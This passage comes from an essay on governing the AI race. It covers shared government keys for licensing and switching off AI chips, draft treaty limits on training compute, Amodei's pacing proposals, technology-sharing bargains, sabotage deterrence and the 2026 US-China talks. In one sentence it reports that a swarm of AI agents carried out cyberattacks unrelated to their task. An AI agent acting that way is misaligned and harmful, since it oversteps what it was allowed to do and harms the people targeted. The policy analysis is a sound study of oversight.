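Petrie and colleagues suggest that several states could share the power to change a chip's rules. The states could share the power to renew its licence in the same way. If five governments each held a key and the chip accepted a licence signed by any three, it would take three refusals to turn the chip off, because the other three governments could still renew the licence if only two refused.

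The table shows how the number of required signatures would affect p and q, the chances of punishment after defiance and after compliance. It assumes that each government decides independently and refuses to sign 80% of the time if the project has broken the rules, and 20% of the time if it has complied.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that block renewal | p | q | Gap between p and q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
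| 1 of 5 | 5 | 0.33 | Below 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

A single government with the same habits would produce a gap of 0.6. The three-of-five rule makes both the threat and the promise more believable, which a coercer acting alone can rarely do. Requiring all five signatures would give every member a veto over relief. UN sanctions on Iran returned in 2025 under a similar rule, which let one party to the nuclear deal restore them.

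These benefits depend on the governments deciding independently. If the key holders were the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and any two of the others always followed Washington, then Washington would control three of the five keys, enough to turn off a compliant project's chips or keep an American project running after a breach. The gap would then fall back to 0.6. To prevent this, the coercer's side and the project's side could hold two keys each and give the fifth to a government that neither controls. That government would decide the outcome whenever the two sides disagreed, so the assurance would be only as good as its reputation. Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely hard to find a third party that all the major powers trust, which is why they turned to hardware.

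A state that can make chips could also leave the arrangement by making them without the enclosure. In a simple model, Petrie and colleagues find that states would stay as long as breaking the agreement gave them at most a 75% chance of winning the race, uncoordinated development carried at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and winning was less than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the balance of power. The last condition is the doubtful one, because a leading project's government may value winning far more than that.

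### Automatic renewal and weaker switches

A 6% chance of wrongful refusal is low for one renewal, but the risk accumulates over repeated renewals. If the project needed a new licence every month, and the governments decided afresh each time, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal in a year would be about 51%. With quarterly licences it would be about 21%. But a longer licence delays the punishment. A project that needed twelve weeks to finish a forbidden run could complete it on a three-month licence.

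Automatic renewal would help prevent unintended lapses. The licence would renew unless three of the five governments signed a finding that the project had broken the rules. If half of the wrongful refusals came from delays or unrelated quarrels, and disappeared when a government had to sign a finding, each government's rate of wrongful refusal would fall from 20% to 10%. The chance of a wrongful lapse in a year of monthly renewals would fall from 51% to about 10%. The threat would also weaken somewhat, since a government might hesitate to sign a finding against an ally's company even when the breach was clear.

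If a chip receives no message, the governments may have found no breach, or the project may have blocked their message. The chip would therefore still need a regularly renewed licence. A computer could renew it automatically, but whoever ran that computer could turn it off. The governments could each run a copy, and any copy could renew the licence until it received three signed findings of a breach. To stop one government from ignoring the findings and renewing anyway, they could run the copies on the same kind of sealed and inspected hardware as the chips.

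Another remedy is to limit what the switch can do. Petrie and colleagues describe a fallback mode in which an unlicensed chip can still work in small groups, and a list of tasks that it will always perform. A lapsed licence could then stop large training runs but leave the project able to serve its customers. The switch would do less irreversible harm, but it would also be a weaker threat. If it did 50 units of harm rather than 100, and a single issuer had a gap of 0.6, complying would reduce the project's expected harm by only 30 units, less than the 40 it would lose by meeting the demand. Under the three-of-five rule the reduction would be 44, and the project would comply. Shared control could therefore make a weaker switch sufficient.

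Keeping the switch weak is difficult. FlexHEG devices might need a software update every three months and stop working without it. Whoever controls the updates could add new restrictions, or turn the chips off by withholding an update. Petrie and colleagues considered building in permanent limits on future updates but judged this probably infeasible in early versions. Engineers would have to define every forbidden change precisely and get the software right the first time, because nobody could correct it later. The governments might not want to limit themselves either. At the least, an update should need as many signatures as a licence, and the old rules should stay in force if the governments can't agree on new ones.

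Petrie and colleagues conclude that the best way to avoid these abuses is probably to use the hardware for verification without forced updates. The chips would prove what the project had done but would keep running even if they revealed a breach, so the supplier could punish one only by stopping deliveries. It would have no control over chips already delivered, which is a serious loss if the project is already close to the capability the supplier fears.

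The project could offset some of that loss with what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment, a rule that an owner places on its own chips and cannot remove for a set time. For example, it could lock in a training cap on its chips for three months in return for three months of deliveries, and each side could check the other's compliance before renewing. The supplier would know that those chips could not exceed the cap, and the project would not have to give anyone else the power to turn them off.

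## Assuring a project that its rivals will not overtake it

A leading AI project could trust its supplier completely and still refuse a training cap. If it holds back for a year while a competitor keeps improving its models, it could lose its lead even though it kept all its chips. Prompt relief, published ladders and shared control of licences protect a project from losing chips, but they don't slow down its competitors.

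Let r be the extra chance that a rival overtakes the project because it complied, and V what that would cost it. The project's expected loss from complying is then D + qC + rV, so it prefers complying to plain defiance when

(p − q)C > D + rV

In the earlier example of a likely punishment and a firm promise, complying leaves the project 40 units better off than defying, so it can tolerate at most 40 units of expected harm from rivals. If losing its lead would leave it 200 units worse off, it will comply only while r is below 20 percentage points. A flawless promise about chips, with q at zero, would raise that limit only to 25 points.

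A supplier can limit rivals that buy chips from it. Taiwan could put the same cap on all its American customers, and the US government could impose one on American companies by law. Chinese developers are harder to cover, because they have their own chip industry and have learned to manage with a restricted supply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The AI Futures Project estimated about a year. By either estimate, if a two-year halt bound only American companies, they would probably lose their lead.

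The table compares four ways of holding rivals back.

| Approach | Who is reassured | Who is left exposed | What somebody must verify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal limits on every frontier project | The leader and its rivals, about each other | The leader, which gives up its lead, and whoever has fewer chips if the deal collapses | Where chips are, what they are running and what researchers are working on |
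| Slowing down at home while restricting rivals abroad | Companies in the leading country | The rivals abroad | Companies' conduct at home, and smuggling and renting abroad |
| Sharing technology with a rival that stays out of the race | The leader | The rival, if the leader then wins | Secret research by the rival, and whether the leader shares what it promised |
| Threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance | States able to carry out the sabotage | Projects that a rival wrongly suspects, and states with no means of sabotage | How close each project is to dominance |

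### Equal limits for everyone

The MIRI draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition that set the same limits for every developer in the world on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The coalition would ban new runs above 10²⁴ operations, approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or about four times the ceiling.

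Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at about half their rated speed would take roughly four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a single hidden cluster of that size would not be an urgent danger.

Better algorithms would gradually undermine these limits. At a threefold gain each year, the rate the draft uses, in a little over four years an unmonitored run could achieve what takes 10²⁴ operations today. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer. Its case that this ban is enforceable is that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services.

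The United States and China would each check the other's compliance independently. If a state broke the rules, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project itself.

A leader that fears a rival gets more from this approach than from any of the others, because the rival has to stop at the same line. But the leader gives up its lead, as the draft openly says the United States would, and the halt might last for decades. D is therefore very large for a company whose value depends on building better models.

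Even with equal limits, China would be in more danger than the United States if the agreement collapsed. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. A developer with OpenAI's chip stock at the end of 2025 could in theory do 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit, in about 13 days if it put every chip into one run. A Chinese developer would need nearly seven weeks at that ratio. China would therefore have good reason to ask for a smaller gap in chips before it signed.

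The MIRI researchers recognise that existing chips would allow a quick breakout. Destroying the chips and the factories might extend the time needed to a decade or more, but they chose to keep the hardware so that people could go on using today's AI. They say the political will for the agreement does not yet exist and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency.

### Slowing down at home while holding China back

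Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026 (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

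His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators employee-level access. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what other companies did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

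According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Amodei also asked Washington in his essay to stop the sale of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on renting chips abroad. These restrictions would reassure American companies. Amodei argued that the United States can slow down only as far as its lead allows, so a longer lead gives it more time for safety.

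Amodei kept both parts of the plan in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes a law that would include a speed limit on AI improving itself, and says the United States should work with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills that Amodei supports for restraining China: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and a chip security bill.

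Parrack, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, argues that the United States can give such an assurance without falling behind. Its lead in AI research is only a few months, but it has about nine times as much compute as China. Extra compute speeds up research less than proportionally, so an American company with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast. At equal capability, the American company could match its counterpart's research effort with less than 30% of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Parrack acknowledges that this could fail if China pooled its companies' compute or if export controls broke down.

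Under the plan, legal limits would bind an American developer's domestic rivals, and a shortage of chips would hold back its Chinese ones. But the same figures look very different to the Chinese government. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China left over for its economy and, if needed, its military.

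Beijing's reply was hostile. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War script. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan quotes, made the most substantial objection. He said Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead over it.

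*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found less hostility outside the official statements. Chinese commentators mostly doubted Amodei's motives or thought the plan impractical. Some influential members of the country's AI policy community said in conversation that they were worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as a response. The state media mainly attacked how Amodei had described China and said little about pacing itself. Their reply is therefore good evidence that Beijing will reject pacing combined with containment, but weak evidence of how it would respond to equal limits.

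Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to use "the threat of throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. Like any threat, this one needs an assurance, so the throttling would have to end if China agreed. Amodei's plan does not offer that assurance, because he wants the export controls to stay in place while the two countries coordinate.

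The plan also depends on Washington's support. The day after the September essay appeared, President Trump played down calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". If an American company slowed down without legal limits on its domestic competitors, they could overtake it long before any Chinese company caught up.

### Giving the party behind a reason not to race

Amodei's plan would hold a rival back by limiting its access to chips. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, ask whether a leader could instead make it worthwhile for the rival to stay behind.

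In their mathematical model, two states compete to develop "transformative AI", and one starts ahead. In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery could be the one that leads to transformative AI, and nobody knows in advance how many it will take. The state that gets there first gains from then on, and the other loses.

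Ordinary discoveries are useful along the way. The two states split the benefit of discoveries they both know, while the leader keeps the whole benefit of those it alone knows. Under the proposed bargain, the state behind gives up research and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either side cheats, the bargain ends and each is free to race.

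Suppose each discovery is worth 0.9 per period, and the leader has made ten while its rival has made eight. The leader receives 5.4 per period and the rival 3.6. If the leader makes an eleventh discovery and shares nothing, its income rises to 6.3. If it shares an older discovery, it receives 5.85 and its rival 4.05. Sharing lowers the leader's income by 0.45 per period, but in return it has no competitor and faces fewer accidents.

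Whether both sides accept the bargain depends on how far the rival is behind. Stafford and Trager give an example in which it works only if the rival is exactly two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the rival has too good a chance of winning to give up. At three or more, the leader feels safe enough to stop sharing. This "Goldilocks effect", as they call it, appears when ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable and the stakes of transformative AI are high. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a state far enough behind stays out of the race anyway. If they are worth too much, the bargain doesn't work at any gap.

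Higher stakes can make the bargain easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1 in the same example, the leader was no longer worried enough about its rival to share anything, whatever the gap between them.

The model also shows why paying a rival to stay out may fail. A rival that takes money and stops its research falls further behind every year, until it can no longer catch up and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A rival that foresees this will refuse the money and race while it still can. Sharing technology avoids this commitment problem because the rival stays close enough to resume the race. By the same reasoning, chips should work better than cash, since a rival that accumulates them keeps some ability to race if the deliveries stop.

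The bargain can hold without perfect monitoring. Stafford and Trager tested one version in which the rival can do research in secret and another in which it can't see what the leader has discovered. In both, the bargain held for some parameter values but not all. Secret research costs money and may cause an accident that reveals it, so a rival that is already receiving useful technology may decide it isn't worth the risk. If the rival can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share technology on a fixed schedule.

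Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Around 40 countries could build a bomb, but only nine have done so. Security guarantees from allies also helped limit the spread. One historian they cite, Swango, denies that the treaty was a bargain of this kind. Some studies link civilian nuclear assistance to later weapons programmes. That risk could be greater with AI, because many methods improve both ordinary and dangerous systems.

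The bargain has a more serious limitation for a supplier that wants to restrain the leader. In the model, the leader still builds transformative AI, and only its rival stops. A leader that also paused would make no new discoveries to replace the ones it shared. If it was six months ahead and shared a month's progress every month, it would have nothing left to share after six months. Sharing could therefore support slower development for a long time, but a complete halt only briefly.

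### Threatening to sabotage whoever pulls ahead

None of these arrangements helps much if a rival refuses to join. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can still deter one another through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, with cyberattacks if possible and physical attacks on data centres if necessary. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other in return.

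In principle, this could reassure a project that accepts a cap. Its government could promise to disable any foreign competitor that tried to break away in the meantime, which would lower r without a treaty. A company would have to rely on its government for this, since it could not lawfully attack a competitor itself.

It is much less clear that MAIM would keep a compliant project safe. A nuclear power can usually tell whether another has launched its missiles, but under MAIM a state has to judge whether a rival is close to dominance and act before the rival achieves it. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney (2025), in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, doubt that states could see each other's progress clearly enough or reliably stop it with sabotage.

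False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 projects make a real bid for dominance, and that a rival's intelligence agency detects 80% of those and wrongly suspects 10% of the others. The agency would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about seven in ten alarms would concern a project that had done nothing wrong. In the formula, q would be high even without bad faith. A state could also use a false alarm as an excuse to damage a competitor and protect its own lead.

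Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would reduce these dangers by making the steps of escalation clear in advance and distinguishing threatening projects from acceptable uses of AI. That would help, but it requires governments to agree on the distinction and let others check that they respect it. MAIM would then look much like the MIRI draft, which also allows members to disrupt a forbidden project. A compliant project would be considerably safer if governments agreed on the distinction than if each rival drew its own.

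### What the leader has to promise

The projects behind the leader also need an assurance that, if they agree to hold back, the leader won't use its advantage to dominate them. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A Townhall column, *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, reports one answer from Beijing. When the columnist mentioned that the United States and the Soviet Union had built up nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis, his Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

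American developers have made this harder by making arguments to American policymakers that Chinese officials can also read. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic writes that democracies must lead in AI, credits their companies with building "the tools for AI dominance", and urges democracies not to squander the advantage. Chinese officials would find it difficult to believe an assurance from a leader that described its goal as dominance.

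A verbal promise would do little to reassure rivals, because nobody could hold a project to it if the project gained a decisive strategic advantage. The reassurance therefore has to take effect while rivals can still respond. For example, the leader's government could give up work on systems meant to disable other countries' nuclear forces and let inspectors confirm it. The leader could also deliver chips or technology early enough for its rivals to use them to resume racing if it broke its word.

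Sharing the decision to resume would also help. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would govern the agreement together through an executive council, so an American company could not lawfully declare the danger over and restart on its own. Amodei's embedded evaluators could provide some reassurance too, but Beijing would be unlikely to trust evaluators an American company had chosen, and would want a say in who they were and what they could report.

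A company can't give all these assurances by itself. Anthropic or OpenAI could promise never to help attack another country, but the US government might take over the technology or insist on using it. A foreign rival therefore needs a promise from Washington as well as from the company, and it would judge Washington's promise partly by how well Washington had kept earlier ones.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

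Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. AI was on the agenda at their May summit in Beijing, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named the weaponisation of AI and "runaway AI" as risks to discuss. But neither side had officially announced any concrete agreement when Trump left, according to ITIF's *Trump Should Judge Every Deal With China by One Question* (2026).

Before the September summit in Washington, the Center for American Progress argued that a slowdown would require mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust, and that important groups might ignore the idea until the American or Chinese government took it up. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports a smaller agreement, under which the two governments would hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow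 Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

The leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI at Shenzhen in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which gives no details of them. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC after returning from Shenzhen about a more specific commitment to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This would go further than a November 2024 accord, described in China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), in which Xi and President Biden agreed that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

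EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. China gives up little by taking this position while it is behind, since most limits would slow the leading country more.

None of these commitments limits the systems that either country may train, lets either inspect the other's data centres, or exchanges chips for restraint. An American developer that accepted a cap would have no more protection from Chinese competitors than it had before the talks. The incident channel could still be useful, because a government that suspected a rival of breaking away could use it to ask for an explanation before cutting off chips or sabotaging a data centre.
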